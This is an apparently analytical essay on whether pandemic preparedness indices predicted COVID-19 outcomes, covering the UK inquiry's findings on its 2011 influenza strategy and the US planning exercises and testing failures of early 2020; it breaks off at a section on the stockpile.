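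The teams measured different outcomes. Bollyky and colleagues examined infections per head and the infection-fatality ratio separately, while Ledesma and colleagues examined deaths, which depend on both. If good preparation cut infections by 10% and the risk of death after infection by 10%, deaths would fall by 19%, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The effect would therefore be 19% in an analysis of deaths but only 10% in each of the separate analyses, and a smaller effect is harder to tell from chance.

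The studies also used different scales. Bollyky and colleagues measured infections on a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to countries such as New Zealand, which had a middling score but kept the virus almost entirely out. Ledesma and colleagues used an ordinary scale, which gives the most influence to the countries with the worst results. The highest CMR was 14.3, eight times the world average.

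The studies may disagree mainly because they adjusted for different factors. Ledesma and colleagues adjusted only for income, while Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for many features of each country's geography and its people's health. With too few adjustments, a study can credit preparedness with the effects of favorable geography or a healthy population. Too many can hide a real benefit. If a good public health service persuaded people to stop smoking, for example, adjusting for smoking removes part of the service's effect. Bollyky and colleagues say that policy can affect body weight, smoking and air pollution. Statistics alone cannot determine which set of adjustments is right, so neither study settles the question.

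### Undercounting, islands and the JEE

In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Nuzzo and others then divided each country's reported COVID-19 deaths by IHME's estimate of the true number to measure how fully it had counted its dead. By this measure, high-income countries reported 74.6% of their deaths and sub-Saharan Africa reported 8.8%. After adjustment for income, a 10% higher GHS score was associated with a 10.6% higher share of deaths reported.

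They then compared GHS scores with deaths 300 days into each country's recorded epidemic, before vaccines were widely available. Countries that scored 10% higher had 9% more reported deaths on average. When they used IHME's estimate of all COVID-19 deaths, those countries had 1% fewer. When they also adjusted for age, it was 10% fewer, though the uncertainty interval just reached zero. Correcting for undercounting and adjusting for age each accounted for about half of the change.

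This analysis also depends on IHME's model. As another measure of undercounting, the team compared excess deaths with reported deaths. Countries with higher scores tended to undercount less in IHME's figures, but the link was not clear in figures from WHO or *The Economist*. Among high-income countries, scores had no clear link with how completely countries reported deaths, even in IHME's figures. Undercounting elsewhere can make the United States and the United Kingdom look worse than Nigeria or India, but it does little to explain why they did worse than other rich countries.

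*Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared JEE scores from 2016 to 2019 with the cases and deaths that 96 countries had reported by 9 July 2021. It lacked these corrections but adjusted for the share of people over 65 and for urbanisation. Countries with higher scores tended to report more infections, but the scores had no clear link with deaths per million or the share of known patients who died. Lee and colleagues think countries with better laboratories found more cases, which is probably right.

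The paper contrasts the United States, which had a JEE score of 82%, with Bangladesh, which scored 46% but reported a quarter as many deaths per million. Differences in age and record-keeping could explain much of that gap. The paper's COVID-19 results also need caution because its summary statistics include an average fatality rate of 16,037, which is impossible for a percentage.

JEE scores matched outcomes better for familiar diseases. Lee and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 2018, less malaria, and more children with a second dose of measles vaccine. These results suggest that the JEE measures something real about a country's health services, but they do not show that the capacities it evaluates caused the better results. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for income, and the JEE scores countries on vaccination.

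Islands complicate all these comparisons. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (2025) divides 193 countries and territories into three groups by their use of the strictest level of control. In every group, average age-standardised excess mortality was between two and five times as high in non-island countries as on islands. If many low-scoring islands did well because they could close their borders, including them with other countries would hide some of the benefit of high scores elsewhere.

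The GHS Index also gave little credit for closing borders. Its indicator for trade and travel rewards countries that have avoided such restrictions, in keeping with the International Health Regulations. Ledesma and colleagues found no link between this indicator and deaths.

### Countries that counted their dead

The best way to avoid the problems with modelled deaths is to study only countries that recorded deaths throughout the pandemic. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* for 59 countries with complete monthly records from 2015 to 2024. For each country, they fitted a straight line to yearly deaths from 2015 to 2019 and extended it to estimate expected deaths in later years. They divided excess deaths by expected deaths, so a ratio of 0.10 means 10% more people died than expected. This ratio roughly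 allows for age, because countries with older populations also have more deaths in normal years.

Across all 59 countries, those with higher GHS scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. This result supports Ledesma and colleagues and does not depend on predicted deaths. From 2022 to 2024, the link was weak and too small to matter much.

Jang and colleagues then analyzed the advanced economies (average GHS score 57.9) and the emerging ones (47.4) separately. Within each group, the link was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. They concluded that the scores mainly reflect broader differences between richer and poorer countries in institutions, health services and living conditions, as well as in preparedness.

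That reading is plausible, but dividing the countries also makes a real effect harder to detect, because each group is smaller than the whole sample and its scores vary less. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that, among high-income countries, a 10% higher score was associated with about 14% fewer infections before vaccines arrived. But those infection figures are IHME estimates, which have the problem that Jang and colleagues avoided. The 59 countries are also richer than the world as a whole, so data from them cannot show whether better preparation saved lives in the poorest countries, where basic capacities were most often missing.

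Jang and colleagues also compared all six categories of the Index together for 2021, adjusting for whether a country was advanced or emerging. Only early detection and the risk environment were significantly linked to lower excess mortality. The categories overlap considerably, so the analysis cannot fully separate their effects, but Ledesma and colleagues found a similar result for the risk environment.

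In 2020 and 2021, deaths not officially attributed to COVID-19 were about 10% above normal in emerging economies but close to normal in advanced ones. Jang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to disrupted health care and other strains on society. However, some of the extra deaths were probably from COVID-19 itself, in patients who were never tested.

### Should an index predict deaths at all?

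*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) argues that researchers have been testing the indices for something they were never meant to do. WHO created its yearly reports to hold states to their treaty obligations. The JEE helps countries find gaps and show donors where money is needed. On this view, an index is useful if it identifies capacities that a good response needs, even if those capacities do not guarantee one.

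They accept that the indices omit important factors such as political leadership and trust. But they argue that governments can ask whether a country has laboratories, while they cannot hold one another accountable for having good leaders. They also doubt that a country's total deaths can measure its success. A country may do badly in the first wave and well once vaccines arrive, and a national total hides differences between social groups and leaves out the economic cost of restrictions.

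Their criticism of single totals is fair, but their claim that the measured capacities are necessary is harder to defend, because a country that lacked a necessary capacity should not have been able to do well. An island that closed its borders early had less need for hospital beds or contact tracers than a country where the virus was already spreading. The capacities a country needs depend on its strategy, and a single score cannot reflect that.

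Stoto and colleagues also misread a study by Ledesma and colleagues. That study tested each category of the Index separately and adjusted only for income, so it cannot show whether laboratories or response plans helped beyond the benefit of an effective government. Stoto and colleagues write that it found the strongest link for the risk environment after controlling for the other five categories, and they take this as a sign that the Index measures both preparedness and social capital.

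In April 2020, the GHS Index team replied to critics on its website that the top rank had never meant the United States was adequately prepared, and that the country had scored zero for public confidence in government. The Index had therefore recorded a serious weakness, but the zero had little effect on the total of 83.5, so the reply is a better argument for reading the separate scores than for publishing a ranking.

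The Index's makers made stronger claims after the favourable 2023 result. *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes Nuzzo as saying that countries which invested before the pandemic "had much better outcomes overall". Jaime Yassif, a vice-president of NTI, spoke of "clear evidence of the immense value" of preparedness. Yet the 2023 paper describes the Index as an inventory of resources and plans that was never intended to predict how countries would respond. If a favourable correlation is evidence for the Index, unfavourable ones must count against it. The 2023 correlation also appeared with only one of three sets of death estimates.

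NTI and its partners have since built a separate index for Africa. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026) announced the index's results in July. NTI's *Africa Health Security Index* is presented as a way to set priorities and find where investment will have the greatest impact. This is closer to the purpose that Stoto and colleagues describe, but it still requires some prediction, because finding where money will do the most good depends on knowing which capacities save lives.

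## Why did the United Kingdom's influenza strategy fail?

A public inquiry with legal powers to demand documents and testimony has examined the preparations behind the United Kingdom's high scores on the GHS Index. Its chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded in *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country was not ready for any catastrophic emergency, let alone COVID-19. Her team gathered more than 200 witness statements and about 18,000 documents, and few other governments have opened their planning to so much scrutiny.

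Much of the evidence concerns the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy, which the Department of Health published in November 2011 after a review of the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. It was the only UK-wide strategy for a pandemic of any kind. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which run their own health services, also adopted it. Nobody had revised it by the time COVID-19 arrived.

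### What the planners assumed

The planners worked from a severe case in which half the population fell ill and, without effective treatment, 2.5% of the sick died. For the 67 million people who lived in the UK in 2020, that comes to

$$67{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.025 = 837{,}500 \text{ deaths}$$

Between 1% and 4% of the sick, or 335,000 to 1.34 million people, would need hospital care. The planners aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three.

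Hallett took these numbers as evidence that officials who called the UK well prepared meant it could manage that many deaths, not prevent them. This is a little unfair to the planners, whose first stated aim was to minimise the harm to health. Hospitals and mortuaries also need to plan for a high number of deaths, and doing so does not mean accepting it. But the planners offered few ways to reduce that number. They thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus abroad or on its arrival in Britain. They expected local efforts to slow its spread to have little effect nationally, and warned against relying on them to buy time.

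Most of the strategy followed from that premise. The government would advise people to wash their hands, limit close contacts and stay at home when necessary, and would trust them to comply. It would encourage healthy people to live normally for as long as possible. Legal compulsion was a last resort. Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018 to June 2021, told the Inquiry that this was a deliberate policy, which the government had reaffirmed in 2017.

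A government can try to slow an epidemic through mitigation or suppression. Mitigation delays and lowers the peak so that hospitals can cope, but most of the same people eventually catch the disease. Suppression restricts contact enough to make infections fall, which protects a large part of the population for at least a time. The UK's planners called the effects of mitigation uncertain and did not mention suppression, so before 2020 officials had not properly considered what either would do to the country.

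The planners also expected a pandemic's severity to depend partly on the public's use of antivirals and vaccines, and gave little thought to stopping a disease for which neither existed. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, told the Inquiry that the Treasury had not planned for people staying at home for months and that, as far as he knew, no other Western finance ministry had either.

Officials thought the strategy would be useful against other diseases as well as influenza, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The planners wrote that the government could adapt it to a disease such as SARS.

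### What happened in early 2020

On 23 March 2020, about twelve weeks after doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cluster of cases, the government ordered people to stay at home. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that officials had devised the lockdown on the spot, with no guidelines for when to impose one and no clear idea of what it would achieve.

Hallett's second report, on decision-making, came out on 20 November 2025. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026), she judged that the response of the UK's four governments was often "too little, too late". Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* says the main finding was that ministers failed to appreciate the scale of the threat. The strategy may have contributed to this, because officials who believe that nobody can stop a virus have little reason to hurry. But ministers could have misjudged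 the threat with any plan, or with none. The report's modelling also needs to be treated with some care. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports*, the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the use of official statistics, wrote to the Inquiry on 19 February 2026 about how the report had presented the modelling.

Testing is the clearest example of how the planners' assumptions limited what the country could do. Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling infectious diseases, had prepared for outbreaks of a few hundred cases. Its chief executive, Duncan Selbie, told the Inquiry that its job was to develop a test and pass it to laboratories, mainly in the National Health Service (NHS). It had no plans for mass testing or mass contact tracing, and it had taken no steps to make laboratory capacity expandable. This made sense if nothing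 could stop the virus from spreading, since testing would then serve only to monitor the epidemic. When ministers decided to try to stop the spread, they had to build a testing and tracing system from scratch. Hancock said the agency made this harder by refusing to use private laboratories.

Hallett accepted that building such a system in advance would have been expensive, but thought it clearly worth the money. She urged the four governments to maintain the essential parts of what they had built so that they could restore it quickly. The government published her seventh report on 19 November 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), it covers the testing, tracing and isolation systems that existed when the pandemic began, the measures that followed until June 2022, and the preservation of capacity for future pandemics.

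The UK also had no system for controlling arrivals. In November 2019 the health department had agreed to a programme of emergency plans, exercises and quarantine facilities at ports, but it was unfinished when the virus reached Britain. Hancock told Hallett that there was "no preparedness at all" for health measures at the border. He partly blamed a 1984 law under which the devolved governments control such measures, although the border itself is the UK government's responsibility.

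The UK did have a pandemic stockpile of protective equipment. Sir Christopher Wormald, the most senior civil servant in the health department, told the Inquiry that supplies never ran out nationally, but that some places ran short and staff had to use the wrong kind. Hancock said it was hard to get supplies out of storage quickly. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacists having to procure their own pandemic PPE* (2026) quotes Hallett's July 2026 report on procurement, which found that the government had not built the stockpile for social care, although care workers needed masks and gowns as much as hospital staff did. The government had also left community pharmacists to buy their own.

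The government then had to buy equipment in a hurry, and Courthouse News' *UK entered pandemic unprepared and wasted billions, Covid inquiry finds* reports that poor planning forced officials to improvise the buying systems. The four governments wasted £9.9 billion of the £14.9 billion they spent on protective equipment, according to STV News' *Billions of taxpayers' money wasted on PPE failures, Covid inquiry finds*. Officials also gave priority to offers from people with political connections, through a "VIP lane" that Hallett called misguided and unfair.

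Some of the £9.9 billion would probably have been lost under any plan, because a government that cannot know how long a shortage will last has good reason to order too much. But a larger and better distributed stockpile would have given officials more time to check what they were buying.

### What the exercises had already shown

British officials had known about many of these gaps for years. The UK had only one confirmed case of SARS in the 2003 epidemic, but officials ran exercises on handling an outbreak. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency, which preceded Public Health England, reported that contact tracing, quarantine and voluntary home isolation had controlled SARS abroad without a rapid test, a vaccine or a treatment. The 2011 strategy left out methods that the government's own experts had reported to be effective. Hallett thinks the mild 2009 influenza pandemic, which hardly tested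 hospitals or stockpiles, had made governments complacent.

Exercise Alice, in February 2016, came closest to what happened four years later. It simulated an outbreak in England of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is also caused by a coronavirus. In the scenario, three patients arrived in hospital, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its own outbreak in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed whether to isolate contacts by law or by request, and whether to use hotels.

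They agreed on 12 actions, including developing a test and a plan to expand its use, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. Nobody was given responsibility for them. Wormald told the Inquiry that the department had partly carried out some of the actions, but it never finished the paper on South Korea or the planning for quarantine. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that a better understanding of how Asian countries had responded might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

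Exercise Cygnus, held eight months after Alice, was much larger and dealt with influenza. More than 950 people from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the NHS, prisons and local bodies spent three days working through the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". In 22 detailed lessons, they identified a shortage of spare capacity in the NHS, in social care and in the handling of the dead. They also warned about the demand on social care if the NHS moved patients there to free beds.

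Exercise Cygnus could not show whether a pandemic could be stopped, because its scenario began after the virus had spread widely. It did change one policy. During the exercise, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. He refused, and officials wrote new protocols for such decisions.

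In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza and came close to questioning the strategy. They agreed that the government should consider whether asking non-essential workers to stay at home would slow the virus, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do this work but left all three points out of its work plan, and the committee never met again.

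The table shows what had become of the main lessons by January 2020, as Hallett reports it.

| Action | Origin | State in January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing paper on South Korea's response to MERS | Alice | Not completed |
| Comparison of quarantine and self-isolation | Alice | Not completed |
| Draft emergency legislation | After Cygnus | Completed |
| Plans for managing excess deaths | After Cygnus | Partly completed |
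| Plans for extra capacity in health and social care | After Cygnus | Not completed |
| Review of the 2011 strategy | After Cygnus | Not completed |
| Stay-at-home advice for non-essential workers | Ministers, February 2017 | Left out of the work plan |
| More radical measures to control transmission | Ministers, February 2017 | Left out of the work plan |

The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting was on 23 January 2020, when the new virus was already spreading in China. A progress table from June 2020 listed 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons as incomplete.

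Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work in 2018 and 2019. Hallett accepts that it caused delays but doubts that the board would have finished on time without it. Records show that in August 2017, before the no-deal work expanded, the official in charge of civil emergencies was already complaining that the health department had committed too few resources to the programme. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer had made the government "match fit" for COVID-19 because it had recruited about 15,000 extra staff. The government had also learned more about its supply chains and built up medicine stocks. These were real benefits, but they did not include a plan for testing or quarantine.

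The government also kept the results from people who could have used them. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health bodies, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, through another organisation's legal action, and did not learn of Alice until autumn 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

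### Why ministers dropped the strategy

When the pandemic struck, the UK government neither followed the 2011 strategy nor adapted it. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it was "woefully inadequate" because it set out how to deal with a disaster and not how to prevent one. Once ministers had decided to prevent infections, they could find little in it to use, as it had no criteria for imposing a lockdown, no plan for mass testing and no system for quarantining large numbers of people.

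Hancock's testimony calls for some caution, because he had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic and it suited him to blame the doctrine he had inherited. Hallett holds him and his predecessors responsible, and points out that by the time he rejected the strategy it was too late to prepare anything else. She treats the government's abandonment of the strategy as evidence that it was not flexible enough, but this shows only that ministers did not adapt it, and the gaps in the document are better evidence of its inflexibility.

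It is harder to explain why nobody had filled those gaps in eight years. Ten witnesses at least partly blamed "groupthink", the tendency of a group to settle on one view and stop questioning it. Two others, including Claas Kirchhelle, the Inquiry's expert on public health structures, rejected that explanation. Hallett acknowledges that "groupthink" describes an outcome without explaining it.

The way the government sought scientific advice is a more concrete explanation. Sir Peter Horby, who chaired its advisory group on new respiratory viruses, said the health department largely decided what the group discussed. Sir Andrew Pollard, who chaired the vaccination committee, said that as far as he knew the department never asked it to consider any pandemic other than influenza. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he would have been surprised if a scientific committee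 had proposed anything as drastic as a lockdown between emergencies unless a senior politician had asked.

Ministers expected the experts to raise any problem, but scientists did not think it was their place to volunteer such advice. Hunt could not recall anyone advising him that the strategy needed updating. Sir Oliver Letwin, who had overseen civil emergencies as a minister, said in retrospect he should have asked whether the experts were answering the right questions.

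International praise made the problem worse. Hancock said he had received assurances that the UK was among the best-prepared countries in the world, and he regarded WHO as an authoritative source for this. Hallett warns that rankings such as the GHS Index can create misplaced confidence. Officials recognised in November 2018, and again a year later, that the strategy needed a "refresh", but they had only minor changes in mind.

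### The wrong virus or the wrong doctrine?

Hallett's list of the strategy's flaws includes that Britain prepared for influenza rather than a coronavirus, and that it planned to manage the casualties, which would have been wrong for any severe virus. Hancock thought the second was a much larger error.

The choice to plan for influenza did matter. A government facing COVID-19 had no antivirals to stockpile, but it had slightly more time to trace contacts than it would have had with influenza. The belief that nobody could contain a new virus was therefore more reasonable for influenza. Officials who had planned for a large coronavirus outbreak would probably have given more thought to tracing and quarantine.

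Officials had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak, in Exercise Alice, but this did not help much because they assumed that the outbreak would stay small. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the NHS set up a programme for dangerous infections such as MERS and SARS, with four specialist centres for airborne diseases that had eight beds between them. Health officials were therefore ready to trace and isolate the contacts of a few patients, or to cope with an influenza pandemic that they did not expect to stop. They were not ready for COVID-19, which spread as widely as pandemic influenza but which several countries held back with methods that British officials kept for small outbreaks. Hallett said she received no adequate explanation for this gap.

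The death toll is further evidence against the doctrine. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that about 1.1% of infected people in the UK died, up to September 2021. At that rate, an epidemic would have killed about 360,000 people if it infected half the population, and about 580,000 if it infected four-fifths. These figures are rough, because they ignore the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused and because vaccines had lowered the fatality rate by 2021, but both are well below the 837,500 deaths in the planners' severe case. COVID-19 was no worse than the emergency the government had planned for, yet ministers were not willing to accept deaths on something like that scale when they faced them.

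It is also unclear whether the doctrine suited influenza. The case for buying time is in one respect stronger for influenza than it was for COVID-19, because influenza vaccine takes a fairly predictable time to make. A government that slowed a severe influenza pandemic would therefore know roughly how long it had to hold out. Yet the planners told officials not to count on buying time. Their main argument was that slowing the spread could not work, and they may have been right about a fast-spreading strain. But they did not examine the question in any depth, and in 2017 ministers discussing influenza alone asked for more radical measures.

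Cygnus is the best evidence that planning for the wrong virus was not the main problem. The exercise simulated an influenza pandemic with a death toll within the planners' range, and its organisers still found the country's plans and capacity inadequate. If severe influenza had arrived in 2020, the government would still have lacked plans for extra capacity in hospitals and care homes. The doctrine explains why ministers abandoned the strategy, but even a government that had stuck to it would have been short of the staff, beds and care places it required.

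### What can be said for the planners

The witnesses Hallett quotes mostly defended the planners, or themselves, without defending the belief that a new virus would inevitably spread through the population.

Osborne said that the Treasury had no reason to plan for a lockdown because nobody had thought one possible until China imposed one in January 2020. This is a fair point about confining a whole country to its homes, which Hallett herself called "hitherto unimaginable", but a weaker defence of the failure to plan for mass testing or quarantine. South Korea had quarantined thousands of people five years earlier, and British officials had discussed its example.

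Catherine Little, one of the Treasury's most senior officials, also said that health and economic risks were too uncertain for the department to write a specific plan for every contingency with the resources it had. Osborne added that a contingency plan is useless if the government cannot pay for it, and credited his control of public spending with allowing later governments to borrow so much. Hallett agreed that a prescriptive plan would have been of little use, but thought the Treasury could have set out a range of pandemics and the main economic options for each. Richard Hughes, chair of the government's independent economic forecaster, similarly said that it may be hard to predict when a catastrophe will happen, but possible to anticipate its broad effects.

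Other officials questioned the value of plans altogether. Wormald said that his department had been "overreliant on plans, period", and that it now wanted flexible capabilities that it could combine to suit the disease. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, said the government could not keep a specific response ready for every eventuality. On this view, a better strategy in 2011 would have achieved little without laboratories and trained staff. That is probably true of testing, which needs both to process samples. It is less convincing for lockdown, because the government mostly lacked answers to questions it could have considered in advance with few resources, such as what would justify a lockdown and whom it would hurt.

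Some people believe that governments should never impose lockdowns, and that the mistake was to abandon the strategy's reliance on voluntary compliance. Hallett acknowledged this view in a sentence and left the question to her later reports, although she agreed that a lockdown should be a last resort. She also commended parts of the strategy, including its aim of weighing the harm from a pandemic against the harm from the response. That aim was right, but the planners' table of proportionate responses was too vague for ministers to use.

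### What has replaced the strategy

The government had still not revised the 2011 strategy when Hallett reported in July 2024, though it had published two broader documents. She criticised the 2022 Resilience Framework for its vague commitments, with some deadlines as late as 2030 and no new money. She thought better of the 2023 Biological Security Strategy, which promised a responsible minister, regular exercises and a system for monitoring biological threats, but it lacked deadlines for measuring progress.

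Hallett recommended a single UK-wide strategy for all emergencies that affect the whole of society, with a section on pandemics. It should cover many scenarios and set out possible responses to each, with their likely effects on health, the economy and vulnerable people. The four governments should reassess it at least every three years. Wormald favoured a different approach. Clara Swinson, another senior official in his department, described its new system as built around "core capabilities and resilience" instead of plans. Hallett wanted both capabilities and plans. She asked for an inventory of the infrastructure and skills the country needs, and for ministers to think through the hard choices before an emergency.

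Hallett also recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It should test the whole course of a pandemic, from the first outbreak to repeated waves over several years, which Cygnus did not do and which was its main weakness. The governments should publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six, naming who will carry out each step. If these rules had existed in 2016, people outside government could have seen that the actions from Alice were unassigned.

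Hallett also wanted red teams, groups of outsiders who look for flaws in official plans and advice. They should include some people who are not experts in the subject, because experts often share the same assumptions. The idea is sensible, but there is some evidence that red teams can fail. Groups with a similar role reviewed the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, and the government still prepared for only one kind of pandemic. She notes that some of these groups had narrow instructions and little say over what they examined, so new ones will need the freedom to choose their own questions.

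The procurement report of July 2026 added 11 recommendations. One is that each of the four governments should train a pool of officials in emergency buying and distribution, according to Dunton (2026), in *Covid Inquiry*. Such training addresses the improvisation of 2020 more directly than a larger stockpile would, since masks expire and the next emergency may require different supplies.

Healthcare Management's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry report recounts 'devastating' impact on healthcare staff and patients* reports that when Hallett's third report came out in March 2026, she welcomed what the four governments had done so far and urged them to carry out the remaining recommendations promptly. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to an online dashboard that tracks progress on the Inquiry's recommendations. The dashboard first appeared in November 2025, and the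 government redesigned it a year later.

The dashboard is more open than anything that existed before 2020, but it is still the government's own account of its progress. Hallett criticised this reliance on self-assessment and proposed an independent body to judge how ready the country is. Officials had also kept a table of progress on the lessons from Cygnus, which correctly showed that most were unfinished. The table had no effect because nobody outside the government could see it and nobody inside was under pressure to act on it.

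## Why did the top-ranked United States do badly?

The British strategy gave ministers little to use once they had decided to stop the virus, but American officials had more to work with. By the end of 2019 they had a checklist that named new coronaviruses as a threat, an updated influenza plan, and the findings of a national exercise that simulated a respiratory virus reaching the United States from China. Yet the country did badly even for a rich one. Ledesma and colleagues calculated a comparative mortality ratio (CMR) from each country's excess deaths and the ages of its people, and the United States had the 41st lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

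### The plans and the exercise

In 2016, staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy, drew on the 2014 Ebola epidemic to write the checklist, titled *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats*. For each phase of an outbreak, it lists questions to ask, the agencies that should answer them, and decisions to put to senior officials. Events abroad could move the government from one phase to the next.

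| Phase | Trigger | Some of the decisions listed |
|---|---|---|
| Elevated threat | One human case, anywhere, of a pathogen with pandemic potential | Whether to develop or buy medical supplies |
| Credible threat | Several human cases anywhere, or significant potential for a public health emergency | Funding, emergency declarations, travel restrictions |
| Initial federal response | Sustained spread between people anywhere, or a declared public health emergency | Protective equipment for workers, rules for authorising new tests and drugs |
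| Deployment and sustained response | Rising US cases or needs beyond a state's resources, then long disruption of services | Use of the national stockpile, priority orders to manufacturers |

By these triggers, the United States had reached the initial federal response by 31 January 2020, when the health secretary declared a public health emergency. Officials following the checklist would by then have asked whether testing was keeping up with the outbreak and whether results were arriving in time. But the NSC staff did not specify how many tests would be enough or what to do if testing fell behind. They offered the checklist as a guide to decisions, to be used alongside the government's operational plans.

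The *Playbook for early response to high-consequence emerging infectious disease threats* was marked as not for public distribution. The Stanford library's record credits its release to the news organisation Politico, which published it in March 2020. A National Security Council official responded that newer biodefence policies had superseded it.

The influenza plan came from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The *Pandemic Influenza Plan* (2017) updated a 2005 plan and set goals for the next decade in seven areas, from surveillance to vaccines. It was less fatalistic than the British plan. Officials expected communities to try to slow the virus from the earliest stages, in the months before a vaccine was widely available. They also admitted that the 2005 plan, written for a very severe pandemic, had given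 no specific guidance for the milder one in 2009.

Much of the update lists achievements. HHS reported that the country could now make enough influenza vaccine for its whole population and that every state had a pandemic influenza plan. The department expected what it had built for influenza to help it respond to other new diseases.

In August 2019 HHS tested these arrangements in a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion. Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part, with 12 states, 74 local health departments and coalitions, and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, described in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), tourists caught a new H7N9 influenza virus in China and carried it home, and the first US case detected was in Chicago. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000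 to die. The estimates of Bollyky and colleagues imply that COVID-19 had killed about 800,000 Americans by September 2021, so the scenario was roughly the right scale.

The exercise exposed confusion about who was in charge. Federal plans made HHS the lead agency in a pandemic, but it had no power to assign tasks to other departments and little money to pay for their help. In an ordinary disaster, such as a hurricane or earthquake, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had both the authority and the money. Some officials thought HHS would lead the whole response. Others thought it would lead only the medical response while FEMA handled the wider consequences, and the exercise followed this second arrangement. Both agencies then sent the White House briefings with different information, and senior officials could not tell which to rely on. The agencies' computer systems could not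 exchange data, so staff copied requests from one to the other by hand.

HHS finished its report in January 2020, the same month the CDC confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. There was hardly time to rewrite national plans between August and January, but participants in earlier events in the same series had already been unsure whether federal disaster law covered a pandemic.

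### The faulty test

Testing was the first part of the US response to break down. The CDC designed its own test, and on 4 February 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, authorised it for emergency use. The CDC sent kits to state and local public health laboratories. Within days, many found that one component gave a positive signal in samples that contained no virus. CDC scientists later traced the kit's problems to contamination and a design flaw. Most of the laboratories could not use the kit and for several weeks had to send samples to the CDC in Atlanta.

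Other laboratories could have filled the gap, but federal rules delayed them. The FDA normally let hospital and university laboratories use, without its review, tests they had developed themselves. After the health secretary opened the way for emergency authorisations on 4 February, those laboratories needed one for a coronavirus test. The procedure was meant to speed up the use of new products, but it delayed tests that already existed. On 26 February federal officials allowed laboratories to use the CDC kit without its faulty component, and on 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories use their own tests while they applied for authorisation.

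The virus had been spreading in the meantime. *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (Dahl, 2020) cites a CDC report that limited community transmission probably began in late January or early February, at levels too low for existing surveillance to detect. A Senate committee later found that CDC surveillance had missed at least half of the cases that entered the country in January and February, according to Just Security's *Lessons from COVID-19*. Officials were assuring the public at the time that the virus was not spreading in American communities. A working test kit would not have prevented all of this, because until late February the CDC recommended testing mainly for people who had been to China or close to a known patient.

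The planners had anticipated part of the problem. The 2016 checklist includes the right question about testing capacity and the right decision about emergency authorisation, but the domestic section has no fallback for a faulty CDC test. The 2017 plan described central distribution as a strength because a federal supply service now sent test materials to all qualified state and local public health laboratories. Central supply is efficient, but a mistake by the supplier affects every laboratory.

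Crimson Contagion could not have revealed this weakness, because its scenario began 47 days after the first American case. The equivalent date in 2020 was in early March, after the weeks lost to the faulty test kit. Britain's Exercise Cygnus also started in the seventh week of its imaginary pandemic. Officials in both countries practiced managing a disease that was already widespread and skipped the period when they might have limited its spread.

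This breakdown fits the idea that the United States had capacity and did not use it. British officials had to build mass testing from almost nothing, while American university, hospital and commercial laboratories already had the skills to run the test. In February, those laboratories needed either a working kit or permission to use their own.

### The depleted stockpile

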